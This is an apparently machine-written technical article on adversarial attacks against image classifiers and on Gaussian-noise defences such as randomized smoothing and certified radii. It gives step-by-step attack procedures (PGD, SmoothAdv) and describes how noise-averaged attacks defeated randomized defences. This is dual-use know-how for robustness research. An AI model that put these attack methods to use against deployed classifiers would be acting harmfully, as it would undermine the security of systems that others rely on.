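# Gaussian noise and adversarial perturbations: what noise averaging reveals about a model and what it distorts

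## Adversarial perturbations, Gaussian noise and smoothed classifiers

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input, usually limited in size, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. In image classification, the change can be so small that a person comparing the two pictures can't see it. Magnified and viewed alone, it usually looks like television static. Gaussian noise changes an image randomly, by adding to each pixel a separate value drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The noise level, σ, is the standard deviation of that curve, and pixel values here run from 0 to 1.

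Some researchers add Gaussian noise inside a classifier to defend it against adversarial perturbations. Others add noise while they compute an attack and average the results over many noisy copies of the image, which often produces a perturbation in which people can name an object, such as the outline of a shark. Whether the averaging reveals the features the network relies on depends on where the researchers added the noise and how much they used.

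### Classifiers, gradients and size limits

An image classifier turns pixel values into one score per class. The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the classifier picks the class with the highest score, as *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) describes. A loss function measures how badly the scores fit the correct class. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the logarithm of the correct class's score, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a score of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

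Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss, while an attacker keeps the weights fixed and uses the input gradient to adjust the image. This gradient gives, for each pixel value, the rate at which the loss would change if that value rose slightly. It contains as many numbers as the image, so one can display it as a picture.

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, so the attacker raises the loss for the correct class. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks the wrong answer in advance (say, "tiger" for a photograph of a cat) and lowers the loss for that class.

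Without a size limit the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace the cat with a tiger. Two common limits are on the perturbation's ℓ2 size and its ℓ∞ size. The ℓ2 size is its ordinary length, the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. The ℓ∞ size is the largest change to any single value. An ℓ∞ limit of 0.02 lets the attacker change every value in the image by 0.02, while an ℓ2 limit lets the attacker make larger changes to a few pixels or smaller changes to all of them. Neither size measures how different two pictures look to a person. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, defends such limits on the narrower ground that they make the attacker's power explicit and reproducible.

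### Projected gradient descent

The simplest gradient attack takes one step, changing every pixel value by the full ℓ∞ limit in whichever direction raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recomputes the gradient each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, argued that PGD is about as strong as any attack that uses only gradients, and *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still describes it as the standard benchmark attack. With a size limit ε and a step size α, PGD runs as follows.

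1. Start from the clean image x, or from a random point within the limit around it.
2. Compute the input gradient of the loss at the current image.
3. Take a step. Under an ℓ∞ limit, move every pixel value by α in the direction of its gradient's sign. Under an ℓ2 limit, move the whole image a distance α along the gradient.
4. Project back into the allowed region. Under an ℓ∞ limit, cut any change larger than ε down to ε. Under an ℓ2 limit, shrink the total change to length ε if it has grown longer.
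5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of rounds, and perhaps restart from another random point.

For the ℓ∞ case, one round is

x_{t+1} = Π( x_t + α · sign(∇L(x_t, y)) ),

where L is the loss, y the correct class and Π the projection. Despite the name, this version climbs the loss. A targeted attack replaces y with the target class and steps the other way.

Mądry and colleagues also restarted PGD many times around the same images, using handwritten digits and small colour photographs. The final losses were nearly identical across restarts, but the end points lay far apart, at angles close to 90 degrees to one another. The same network and image therefore have many different perturbations that work about equally well, and which one an attacker finds depends a good deal on the attack procedure. Even if one of them looks like something recognizable, most of the others may not.

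### Smoothed classifiers

A smoothed classifier puts noise around an existing network, the base network. To classify an image it makes many copies, adds fresh Gaussian noise to each, runs the base network on all of them and combines the outputs. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, used the hard form, a majority vote:

g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P( f(x + noise) = c ),

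where f(x) is the single class that the base network returns. The soft form averages the base network's scores instead and returns the class with the highest mean score.

The two forms usually agree, but they can give different labels. Suppose that on 60% of noisy copies the base network scores "dog" at 0.55 and "cat" at 0.45, and on the other 40% it scores "cat" at 0.95 and "dog" at 0.05. The majority vote gives "dog". The mean scores are 0.35 for "dog" and 0.65 for "cat", so the soft form gives "cat". The difference matters to attackers because a vote discards the graded scores needed to compute gradients. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (Salman, Yang and colleagues, 2019) uses the soft form to attack the hard one.

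Lecuyer and colleagues built the forerunner of both, a defence called PixelDP. It averaged scores, and it could add the noise either to the image or after one of the network's later layers. Its guarantee came from differential privacy, which bounds how far the output of a randomised computation can shift when one record in a database changes. PixelDP treated the image as the database and its pixels as the records.

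Nobody can compute the vote or the mean exactly for a neural network, so users estimate it by sampling. Cohen and colleagues could classify an image from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, in 0.15 seconds using 100 noisy copies. At that sample size, their procedure gave no answer for 12% of images because the leading class was not clearly enough ahead.

### The certified radius

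What smoothing offers in return for this expense is a proof. Suppose the base network returns class A on noisy copies of x with probability at least pA, and returns any other given class with probability at most pB. Cohen and colleagues proved that the smoothed classifier then returns A for every perturbation of x with ℓ2 length below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This R is the certified radius. The function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a position on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A probability of 0.5 gives 0, and 0.9 gives 1.28. If σ = 0.5, pA = 0.9 and pB = 0.1, the difference between Φ⁻¹(0.9) = 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) = −1.28 is 2.56, and multiplying it by σ/2 = 0.25 gives an R of about 0.64. With the same σ, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01 give a radius of about 1.16.

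The result holds for any base network because it depends only on how much two Gaussian distributions with nearby centres overlap. *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?* (Kaur, Cohen and Lipton, 2019) gives the same formula for the soft form, with mean scores in place of probabilities.

For fixed pA and pB, the radius grows with σ, but more noise also makes images harder for the base network to classify. If σ doubles to 1.0 and pA falls to 0.7 as a result (with pB at 0.3), the radius drops to about 0.52. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images as correct out to a radius of 0.5 using σ = 0.25, and only 12% out to a radius of 3.0 using σ = 1.0. Accuracy on clean images, without any certificate, fell from 67% to 44% between the same two settings. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) chooses σ separately for each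 image because no single noise level does well at both small and large radii.

The guarantee covers only the smoothed classifier, so the base network, run once on an image without added noise, may be as easy to fool as before. Because the guarantee depends on sampling, it holds with high probability, not certainty. According to *LipNeXt* (2026), the rate of false certificates is usually below 0.1%, and certifying each image takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs of the network. Even so, a certificate is a different kind of evidence from a failed attack. As Zhao points out, an attack is a search and may miss a perturbation that exists.

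### Four places where noise can enter

An attacker can make noisy copies of an image, compute the input gradient at each and follow the mean, called the noise-averaged gradient. The target can be an ordinary network, trained on clean images with no defence, and the final image it receives need not contain random noise. Menn, Feng and colleagues (2023) used a similar method in *Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations*. They ran a complete attack on each noisy copy and averaged the resulting perturbations over both the noise and 270 different networks.

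**The deployed classifier.** This is smoothing. The defender adds noise to every image that arrives, and the attacker has to beat the combined answer.

A developer can add noise to the training images, and the resulting noise-trained network can then run without noise. In practice, noise training and smoothing are nearly always used together. Cohen and colleagues explain that at moderately high σ, noisy images have almost nothing in common with natural ones, so there is no particular reason to expect a network trained only on clean images to classify noisy ones correctly. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) found that the certified accuracy of smoothed classifiers drops sharply without noise training, even though the theorem applies equally with or without it. Defenders can also remove the noise before classification,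 as Sun and colleagues do with an image-generating model.

You can add random noise to a finished adversarial image and check whether the model still gives the same wrong answer. This tests how precisely the perturbation has to be placed. The noise comes after the attack, so it doesn't affect the choice of perturbation.

People often cite results about adversarial perturbations, Gaussian noise or smoothed classifiers as if they applied to one of the others. Cohen and colleagues distinguish smoothing, which uses a network's tolerance of random noise to build a new classifier, from earlier work that treated this tolerance as a guide to how well the same network tolerates adversarial perturbations. When Kaur and colleagues attacked an ordinary network, they got what looked like a grainy copy of the original photograph, while attacking a smoothed one gave images that resembled the target class.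 But the smoothed classifier's base network was trained with noise, the classifier also used noise in deployment, and the attacker averaged gradients over 20 noisy copies per step. The comparison shows that these together produce recognisable images, but cannot by itself show that the averaging is responsible.

### How much noise

A 224 by 224 colour image has three values per pixel, or 150,528 in all. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ on that many values has an almost constant length, close to σ√150,528, or about 388σ. The length is about 7.8 at σ = 0.02 and about 194 at σ = 0.5, where nearly every draw falls within 1 of 194.

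| Noise level σ | Length on a 224 by 224 colour image | Example of use |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 7.8 | Menn and colleagues, in computing perturbations with an iterative gradient attack |
| 0.05 | 19 | Menn and colleagues, with two attacks that look for very small perturbations |
| 0.25 | 97 | Cohen and colleagues, in training and deployment |
| 0.5 | 194 | Kaur and colleagues, in training, deployment and the attacker's gradient |

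The noise levels in the main studies therefore differ by a factor of up to 25. At σ = 0.02, a noisy photograph looks much like the original. At σ = 0.5, a typical random change is half the full range from black to white, and only coarse shapes remain easy to make out. Gradients computed on these two kinds of image may have little in common.

Perturbation sizes vary just as widely. Menn and colleagues tested perturbations that change every value by 0.02, which on an image of this size gives a length of about 7.8, the same as their weakest noise. Kaur and colleagues allowed a length of 40. The certified radius of 0.64 from the worked example is much smaller than both. Spread evenly over the image, it would change each value by less than half a step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. The noise behind that certificate is about 300 times longer. Noise this long can leave the class unchanged because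 its length is spread over 150,528 independent directions. Along any one direction fixed in advance, including that of a particular adversarial perturbation, noise of σ = 0.5 typically moves the image by only about 0.5.

Menn and colleagues interpret the shapes in their averaged perturbations as features that the networks depend on and that clutter hides in any single perturbation. But averaging cancels whatever differs between noisy copies and keeps what they share, so it could favour broad, coherent shapes even if the original network relies heavily on fine detail that averaging removes. People would recognise something in the result in either case, so recognition alone cannot show whether the shapes reflect what the model uses or what the procedure favours.

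## What averaging over noise does to the gradient of a fixed network

Noise averaging does not change a network's weights, so any shape in the averaged gradient comes from how that network responds to noisy images. The average is the exact gradient of a different function, not the network's gradient at the original photograph, and we can work out fairly precisely how the two functions differ.

### The gradient of a smoothed function

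Let f(x) be a single number that the network computes from an image x, such as its score for "tiger", and let δ be Gaussian noise with noise level σ. The smoothed function is

f_σ(x) = E[ f(x + δ) ],

where E means the average over all possible draws of the noise. This operation is a Gaussian convolution. It replaces the score at each image with a weighted average of the scores at other images, and the weights follow a bell curve centred on x. Applied to class scores, it gives the soft form of a smoothed classifier.

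Moving x slightly moves every noisy copy by the same amount, so the slope of the average equals the average of the slopes:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ ∇f(x + δ) ].

The right-hand side is the noise-averaged gradient. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that the equation holds if f is locally integrable and its gradient grows no faster than a polynomial. Many image networks consist of ReLU units, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Their scores have kinks but no jumps, and the kinks don't invalidate the equation.

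The equation applies to whichever scalar f represents. If f is the loss, averaging its gradients gives the gradient of the average loss. The average loss differs from the loss of the average score, and attackers have to choose between them. *Parallel Stochastic Gradient-Based Planning for World Models* (2026) uses the same identity to justify a search that starts with strong noise and gradually reduces it, so the gradient is smoother but less accurate at first and becomes more accurate as the noise falls.

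### Stein's lemma

A hard label breaks the equation above. If f is 1 when the network answers "tiger" and 0 otherwise, its gradient is zero at almost every image, and so is the average of those gradients. But the smoothed function still has a slope, because moving x changes the proportion of noisy copies that the network calls a tiger. To find this slope, write the average as an integral over noisy images t = x + δ:

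f_σ(x) = ∫ f(t) φ_σ(t − x) dt,

where φ_σ is the density of the noise. Now x appears only in the density, so one can differentiate without touching f. The gradient of φ_σ(t − x) with respect to x is φ_σ(t − x) times (t − x)/σ², and t − x is just δ. The result is Stein's lemma:

∇f_σ(x) = E[ δ f(x + δ) ] / σ².

We weight each noise pattern by the score it produced, then average the weighted patterns. Patterns that raise the score get more weight, so the average points towards higher scores.

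Suppose the score jumps from 0 to 1 across a flat boundary 0.05 away from the photograph. The network's own gradient at the photograph is zero. The slope of the smoothed function there is largest, about 4.8, when σ equals the distance to the boundary. At σ = 0.01 it is only 0.00015, because hardly any noisy copies cross the boundary. At σ = 0.5 it is 0.8, because nearly half of the copies already cross the boundary and a small step changes that fraction little.

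Stein's lemma needs no derivatives of the network, but it takes many noise draws to give an accurate estimate. *The Cost of Mismatch* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, gives the formula for a version that subtracts f(x) from each score to reduce the scatter. For a linear score on an image with 150,528 values, an estimate from a single draw is typically 388 times as long as the true gradient. Reducing the error to the length of the true gradient takes about 150,000 draws, whereas computing the network's gradient at one noisy copy would give the exact answer. Salman and colleagues found an attack based on Stein's lemma quite weak, and they thought the number of draws it needs was probably the reason.

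### A ripple on a slope

A function of one variable shows what the averaging removes. Take

f(x) = x + 0.05 sin(100x).

The ripple never moves f more than 0.05 away from the straight line, but differentiating multiplies its height by 100, so the slope of f is 1 + 5 cos(100x). Averaging cos(k(x + δ)) over the noise gives cos(kx) multiplied by exp(−k²σ²/2). Averaging therefore leaves the constant slope of 1 unchanged and shrinks the ripple very quickly as σ grows.

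| Noise level σ | Fraction of the ripple left | Height of the ripple in the slope | Range of the slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 5 | −4 to 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.61 | 3.0 | −2.0 to 4.0 |
| 0.02 | 0.14 | 0.68 | 0.32 to 1.68 |
| 0.05 | 0.000004 | 0.00002 | 1.00 |

Without noise, the slope is negative at about 44% of positions, even though f rises by about 1 as x goes from 0 to 1. Averaging over noise with σ = 0.02 makes the slope positive everywhere.

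Whether the plain slope or the averaged slope describes f better depends on how far one moves. Starting from x = 0, a move of 0.01 raises f by 0.052. The plain slope of 6 gives a close estimate of 0.06, while the averaged slope of 1 gives 0.01. A move of 0.5 raises f by 0.487, and here the averaged slope gives the close estimate, 0.5, while the plain slope gives 3.0. An attacker with a small size limit would therefore do well to exploit the ripple. If an ordinary network's score behaves like this, its static-like perturbations and the averaged ones both show real but different properties of the network.

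### Why averaging cannot draw a shape by itself

In a linear model, f(x) = w·x + b, the gradient is the weight pattern w at every image, so averaging it over noise gives w again, at any noise level and with any number of draws. If w looks like static, the noise-averaged gradient looks like the same static. Averaging also leaves the gradient of a quadratic function unchanged, because the gradient rises on one side of x by as much as it falls on the other.

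Noise averaging combines the gradients at different noisy copies of an image, pixel by pixel. Any shape in the result must already be present, perhaps faintly, in those gradients. Blurring a picture of the gradient is different because it mixes each pixel with its neighbours, which would turn static into soft blobs for any network.

Those images may be nothing like the photograph, though. At σ = 0.5, practically every noisy copy lies far from the original, so the averaged gradient reflects how the network responds to very noisy images. Averaging can't create a feature that the network lacks, but it can emphasize one that has little effect on the network's output for the clean photograph.

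### SmoothGrad

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) introduced noise averaging as a way to explain a classifier's answers. People already used the gradient of a class score as a map of which pixels mattered, but the maps looked noisy. Smilkov and colleagues tracked the derivatives for a single pixel while moving from a photograph towards a copy with noise of σ = 0.01. The change was invisible to people, and the network classified every image along the way correctly, yet the derivatives fluctuated sharply. They conjectured that these fluctuations were "essentially meaningless local variations" and that a local average would be more informative.

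Noise of 10% to 20% of the pixel range (σ of 0.1 to 0.2) gave maps that kept to the object fairly well, and using more than 50 noisy copies made little visible difference. Training on noisy images also sharpened the maps, separately from averaging. Smilkov and colleagues judged all this by eye, since nobody knows what a correct map would look like. They acknowledged that the scattered pixels might really be central to the network's decision, or that the sharpening might have another cause, such as noise affecting different textures differently. Bacha and George (2025), in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models*, still use the method with similar settings, averaging over 50 copies at 10% noise, partly to make their maps more visually appealing.

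Whether averaging makes a map more faithful to the network depends on how faithfulness is measured. Ye (2024), in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps*, found that stronger noise made maps less faithful to the plain gradient but more stable when the training data changed. *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity for Explanations* (2019) measured how badly a map predicts the change in a network's output when the input changes. On handwritten digits, this error fell and then rose as the smoothing radius increased from 0.1 to 2.0. The two results are compatible because averaging can only move a map away from the plain gradient, but a moderate amount can bring it closer to the network's response to moderate changes in the input, just as the averaged slope did better for the move of 0.5.

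For photographs, Smilkov and colleagues got clearer SmoothGrad pictures by taking the absolute value of each derivative. Sarpong and Commey point out that averaging absolute values does not give the gradient of the smoothed function, because positive and negative swings no longer cancel. The resulting picture is not the gradient of any function. In the ripple example at σ = 0.05, the signed average is 1.0 and the average absolute slope is about 3.2, so the two kinds of picture aren't interchangeable as evidence. An attacker needs the signs to know which way to change each pixel, so a noise-averaged attack uses the signed version.

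*Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative* (2018) disputes that SmoothGrad smooths the gradient. It describes the result as approximately the plain gradient plus a series of higher-order derivatives that depend on σ. For a smooth function, the two accounts are compatible, because expanding the smoothed gradient around x produces such a series.

However, the series is a poor way to estimate the effect of averaging. In the ripple example at σ = 0.05, individual terms grow to about 30,000 times the height of the ripple before they cancel to almost nothing. In a ReLU network, the scores before conversion to probabilities are piecewise linear, so every higher derivative is zero away from the kinks. The series would then show no effect from averaging, even though noisy copies cross many kinks and the average changes considerably.

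### Sampling error and the change of function

An attacker can average over only a finite number of noisy copies, which adds sampling error. In the ripple example with σ = 0.05, the slope of the smoothed function at x = 0 is 1. The slope at a single noisy copy typically differs from this by about 3.5. Averaging reduces the error to about 0.8 with 20 copies, 0.5 with 50, and 0.05 with 5,000. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of copies, a rate that *Value bounds and Convergence Analysis for Averages of LRP attributions* (2025) also cites for SmoothGrad.

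The network's own slope at x = 0 is 6. The gap between 6 and 1 arises because averaging over noise changes the function, so taking more draws won't close it. *The Cost of Mismatch* bounds this gap by Lσ√d, where d is the number of input values and L is the fastest rate at which the gradient can change.

The number of noisy copies and the size of the noise are easy to confuse because both affect how grainy the gradient picture looks. When Salman and colleagues attacked smoothed classifiers, using more than 128 noisy copies did not noticeably improve the attack. That plateau means that sampling error no longer limits the attack, but the average may still differ from the base network's gradient.

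### How the noise level selects what appears

Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, extend the ripple argument to whole networks. One can write a suitably well-behaved function as a sum of waves with different frequencies. Taking the gradient multiplies the height of each wave by its frequency k, which exaggerates fast variation. Averaging over noise multiplies it by exp(−k²σ²/2), which suppresses fast variation. The combined factor,

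k · exp(−k²σ²/2),

is small for very slow and very fast waves and largest at k = 1/σ. The averaged gradient therefore favours a band of frequencies, centred on k = 50 at σ = 0.02 and on k = 2 at σ = 0.5.

Changing σ can also change which pixels look important. For example, the score a + 0.05 sin(100b) depends on two pixels, a and b. When both are zero, its derivative without noise is 1 for a and 5 for b. At σ = 0.02, the derivative is still 1 for a but only 0.68 for b, so the order has reversed even though the network is the same. Mehrpanah and colleagues show maps from one standard network, ResNet-50, that differ visibly as σ varies, and they warn against adjusting the noise until a map matches what one expects. The same warning applies to recognisable perturbations. If a shark appears at one noise level and not at others, the choice of σ partly explains why it appears.

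Their analysis concentrates on averages of squared gradients, for which the formula is less reliable. The formula implies that a fast wave's contribution shrinks toward zero as σ grows. But in the ripple example, the average squared slope settles at 13.5, and 12.5 of that comes from the ripple, because squares can't cancel. The factor above is exact for the signed average that attackers follow.

Mehrpanah and colleagues also point out that the signed average can miss important features. By Stein's lemma, if adding a noise pattern changes the score by as much as subtracting it does, the two contributions cancel. A feature that lowers the score whether it gets brighter or darker can therefore matter a lot to the network without appearing in the averaged gradient.

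### Fast variation is not fine detail

The frequencies in this argument describe how quickly the output changes as pixel values change, not how fine a pattern looks within the image. Averaging leaves the gradient of a linear model unchanged, even if its weights form a one-pixel checkerboard, the finest possible spatial pattern. Conversely, suppose the score is 0.05 sin(100 u·x), where u is a broad, soft shape scaled to length 1. Every gradient of this network is a multiple of u, yet averaging over noise with σ = 0.05 reduces the gradient almost to zero.

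In trained networks, the two kinds of frequency do tend to go together. Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) argue in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* that where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, as in photographs, abrupt changes in a network's output show up as fine grain in its gradient. Their proof relies on a linear approximation around a single sharp change. On three image collections, they also trained networks that differed only in whether they used ReLU or a smoother version of it, and the smoother networks had less grainy gradients.

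The amount of grain SmoothGrad removes varies by network. The same team measured the average spatial frequency of gradient maps over 1,000 images. SmoothGrad lowered it by about 27% in a simple convolutional network, about 6% in ResNet-50, and less than 1% in a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. The team uses this change as a proxy for the gap between the network's gradient and the smoothed one, but the proxy is rough because two gradients can be equally grainy and still point in different directions. Still, the spread suggests that the clean look of averaged gradients depends heavily on the network.

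### From a limit on the slope to the certified radius

Smoothing also limits how steep a score can be, and the certified radius follows from that limit. Let p be the smoothed score for one class, with f between 0 and 1. By Stein's lemma, the slope of p in a unit direction u is E[(u·δ) f(x + δ)]/σ². Salman and colleagues show that, for a given p, this slope is largest when f is 1 on the noisy copies furthest along u and 0 on all the others, as it would be for a base network with a flat decision boundary. The slope is then φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve, and no base network can exceed it. At σ = 0.5, the limit is 0.80 when p is 0.5 and 0.35 when p is 0.9.

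Measuring the score as Φ⁻¹(p) instead of p makes the limit the same everywhere. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), which cancels the φ in the previous formula, so Φ⁻¹(p) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of distance. If an attacker moves the image a distance r, the leading class's Φ⁻¹(pA) falls by at most r/σ and a rival's Φ⁻¹(pB) rises by at most r/σ. The label can't change until the two meet, which requires

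r ≥ (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

This is the certified radius R. In the earlier example with σ = 0.5, the gap is 2.56 and closes by at most 4 per unit of distance, so R = 2.56/4 = 0.64, as before.

An attack on a smoothed classifier must therefore be at least as large as R, while an ordinary network comes with no such minimum. Lowering a class's smoothed score from 0.9 to 0.1 at σ = 0.5 takes a perturbation of length 1.28 or more. Larger perturbations are easier to see whatever they contain, so size may explain some of the difference in appearance between attacks on smoothed and ordinary networks. The theorem doesn't cover a noise-averaged attack on an ordinary network, but an attacker who ignores the ripple gives up the most efficient way to change the score and will probably need a larger perturbation for the same effect.

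Perturbation size can't be the full explanation, because enlarging static only makes it stronger. Kaur and colleagues found the contrast between ordinary and smoothed networks using the same size limit for both.

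## Attacks on smoothed classifiers and what they measure

Averaging gradients over noise is optional when attacking an ordinary network, but practically necessary against a smoothed classifier. The smoothed classifier's prediction depends on many noisy copies of the input, and the gradient at any single copy is a poor guide to that prediction. A successful attack also helps check a certificate, because it gives an upper bound on the classifier's robustness to compare with the certificate's lower bound.

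### Expectation over transformation

A random defence changes the image or the network randomly on every call, so a gradient computed on one call depends on a random choice that will not be repeated. With expectation over transformation, the attacker instead looks for a perturbation that works well on average over the changes the defence might make. At each step, the attacker samples several of these changes, computes the gradient through each and follows the mean. If the random change is added Gaussian noise, this mean is the noise-averaged gradient.

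Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) introduced the method in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to fool ordinary networks in the physical world, where the usual perturbations often stop working when the camera angle or lighting changes. They took 1,000 ImageNet photographs, picked a random target class for each, and optimised the perturbations over random rescaling, rotation, shifts, brightness changes and Gaussian noise. On average, the network gave the target class on 96.4% of randomly changed versions. They also 3D-printed a turtle that the network labelled a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs. Perturbations generally had to be larger to work across a wider range of changes.

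Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attacked defences that relied on randomness by averaging gradients over random samples. One defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had tested it with an attack that used a small, fixed set of resizing patterns, which left accuracy at 32.8%. They had dismissed an attack over many more patterns as "computationally impossible". Sampling new patterns at every step cut accuracy to zero, even when an attack counted as a success only if the classifier was wrong ten times out of ten. Another defence randomly switched off units inside the network. Averaging ten gradients per step, after fixing a numerical fault in them, reduced its accuracy to zero at an ℓ∞ limit of 0.031.

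According to *Attacking Adversarial Defences by Smoothing the Loss Landscape* (2022), researchers who propose a random defence now have to run checks of this sort. Attackers have also used Gaussian sampling against non-random defences whose gradients are unusable for other reasons. The computation is much the same in both cases, but averaging recovers the gradient of the classifier the defender actually runs only if the defender adds noise. Otherwise, it gives the gradient of a smoother substitute.

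Salman and colleagues built SmoothAdv, an attack on smoothed classifiers, by combining this averaging with PGD. With m noisy copies and an ℓ2 limit of ε, the attack runs as follows.

1. Start from the clean image, and draw m noise patterns at the defender's noise level.
2. Add each noise pattern to the current image.
3. Run the base network on the m copies and average its scores for the correct class.
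4. Compute the gradient, with respect to the image, of minus the logarithm of that average.
5. Step along the gradient, project back to within ε of the clean image, and repeat from step 2 with the same noise patterns. Reusing them helps to keep the attack stable.

The defender adds fresh noise to the finished image, so the perturbation has to work on noise patterns that the attacker never sampled.

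### The loss of the mean and the mean of the losses

Steps 3 and 4 average the scores first and take the logarithm afterwards. Reversing the order looks harmless but gives a different attack. If F is the base network's score for the correct class, the two objectives are

loss of the mean score: −log E[ F(x + δ) ],

mean of the losses: E[ −log F(x + δ) ].

Salman and colleagues argue that an attack on the smoothed classifier has to maximise the loss of the mean score, because the soft form of the classifier uses E[F(x + δ)] as its score. Maximising the mean of the losses instead searches for a perturbation that still fools the base network when Gaussian noise is added.

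Suppose the attacker draws two noisy copies, and the base network gives the correct class a score of 0.9 on one and 0.001 on the other. The network already misclassifies the second copy. The mean score is 0.4505, and the loss computed from it is about 0.80. The separate losses are about 0.11 and 6.91, and their mean is about 3.51.

The gradients differ more than these totals suggest. The gradient of the loss of the mean is a weighted average of the two copies' loss gradients, with each copy weighted by its share of the total score. The copy that scores 0.9 gets 99.9% of the weight, so the gradient comes almost entirely from the copy that the attacker has not yet fooled. The mean of the losses weights both copies equally, so it can reward the attacker for further lowering the score of a copy that is already fooled, as two possible changes to the scores show.

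| Change | Gain in the loss of the mean | Gain in the mean of the losses |
|---|---|---|
| Correct-class score on the unfooled copy falls from 0.9 to 0.4 | 0.81 | 0.41 |
| Correct-class score on the fooled copy falls from 0.001 to 0.0001 | 0.001 | 1.15 |

With only two classes, the top-row change would gain the attacker another vote and the bottom-row change would gain none. Measured by the mean of the losses, though, the bottom-row change is almost three times as good for the attacker.

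Cohen and colleagues attacked their own smoothed classifiers using the mean of the losses, while noting that it was "not actually the attack objective of interest". Salman and colleagues report that these attacks were ineffective. Cohen and colleagues used 1,000 noisy copies at each of 20 steps, so sampling error probably doesn't explain why the attacks failed.

This failure need not extend to targeted attacks, where the weighting is reversed. There F is the score for the target class, and the attacker wants to raise it. If the two copies give the target class scores of 0.9 and 0.001, the loss of the mean puts 99.9% of its weight on the copy already classified as the target. The mean of the losses weights the copies equally, and since the loss is much steeper at low scores, it pushes hardest on the lower-scoring copy. Athalye and colleagues maximised the mean logarithm of the target score,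 which is the same as minimising the mean of the losses, and their targeted attacks worked well. They were also attacking an ordinary network and wanted a perturbation that would survive random changes.

The interpretation of a recognisable perturbation depends on the attack's objective. A perturbation found using the loss of the mean describes the smoothed classifier. One found by applying the mean of the losses to an ordinary network is a genuine perturbation of that network, but the attacker has selected it for surviving noise. The network may have many other perturbations that noise would undo, and those may look like static.

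Even the loss of the mean is an approximation when the deployed classifier takes a vote, because this loss uses averaged scores rather than vote counts. Salman and colleagues point out that an attacker could sharpen the base network's scores towards 0 and 1 before averaging them. This would bring the average closer to the vote but make its gradient harder to follow. They left open whether it would produce a stronger attack.

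### Estimating the gradient

The expectation in either objective covers every possible noise pattern, so attackers have to estimate it from a sample. SmoothAdv uses a plug-in estimator, which replaces the true average with a sample average. The resulting loss estimate is biased because the expected logarithm of a sample average differs from the logarithm of the true average. For example, if scores of 0.9 and 0.001 are equally likely, the true loss is 0.80, but the plug-in estimate averages 3.51 with one draw, 2.15 with two and 0.86 with ten.

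The bias harms the attack less than you would expect from these numbers. The gradient of the plug-in loss is the negative of the average score gradient, divided by the average score. The division changes only the gradient's length, and PGD under an ℓ2 limit moves a fixed distance at each step. The direction of each step therefore comes from an unbiased average of score gradients.

Salman and colleagues tested SmoothAdv with 1 to 128 noise draws on the smoothed classifiers of Cohen and colleagues for CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32 by 32 colour images in ten classes. With one draw, SmoothAdv did worse than plain PGD on the base network, which does not account for the smoothing. One draw leaves nothing to average, so the two objectives give the same direction. The attack grew stronger with more draws until it levelled off at about 128.

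The attack based on Stein's lemma uses an unbiased estimator and can target the vote directly, but it was much weaker at the same sample sizes, probably because its estimates have high variance. When an attacker can draw only a limited number of samples, low variance matters more than an unbiased estimate.

### Certified accuracy and accuracy under attack

Certified accuracy at a radius r is the share of test images that a smoothed classifier labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. Since no perturbation shorter than r can change those labels, certified accuracy is a lower bound on the classifier's true accuracy against the best possible attacker, apart from a small chance of sampling error. Accuracy under a particular attack is an upper bound, because a better attack might succeed on more images. If certified accuracy is 40% and accuracy under attack is 60%, the true accuracy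 is between 40% and 60%.

Even when the bounds on robust accuracy are far apart, they can show that one classifier is more robust than another. Salman and colleagues also used SmoothAdv during training, attacking the smoothed classifier, adding noise to the resulting images and training the base network on them. On CIFAR-10, the certified accuracy of the new classifiers, which is a lower bound, was higher than the accuracy under attack of the older ones, which is an upper bound. The new classifiers were therefore more robust, although the exact robustness of both sets was unknown. Training on perturbations that attacked only the base network gave noticeably worse certificates, which supports their view that attacking the smoothed classifier is a separate problem.

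The bounds can differ for several reasons. One is that the certified radius allows for the worst base network consistent with the measured probabilities. Cohen and colleagues proved that no larger radius can be certified from those probabilities alone, because for any longer perturbation, some base network with the same probabilities would change its answer. A real network may be much less vulnerable in most directions, in which case the certificate understates its robustness.

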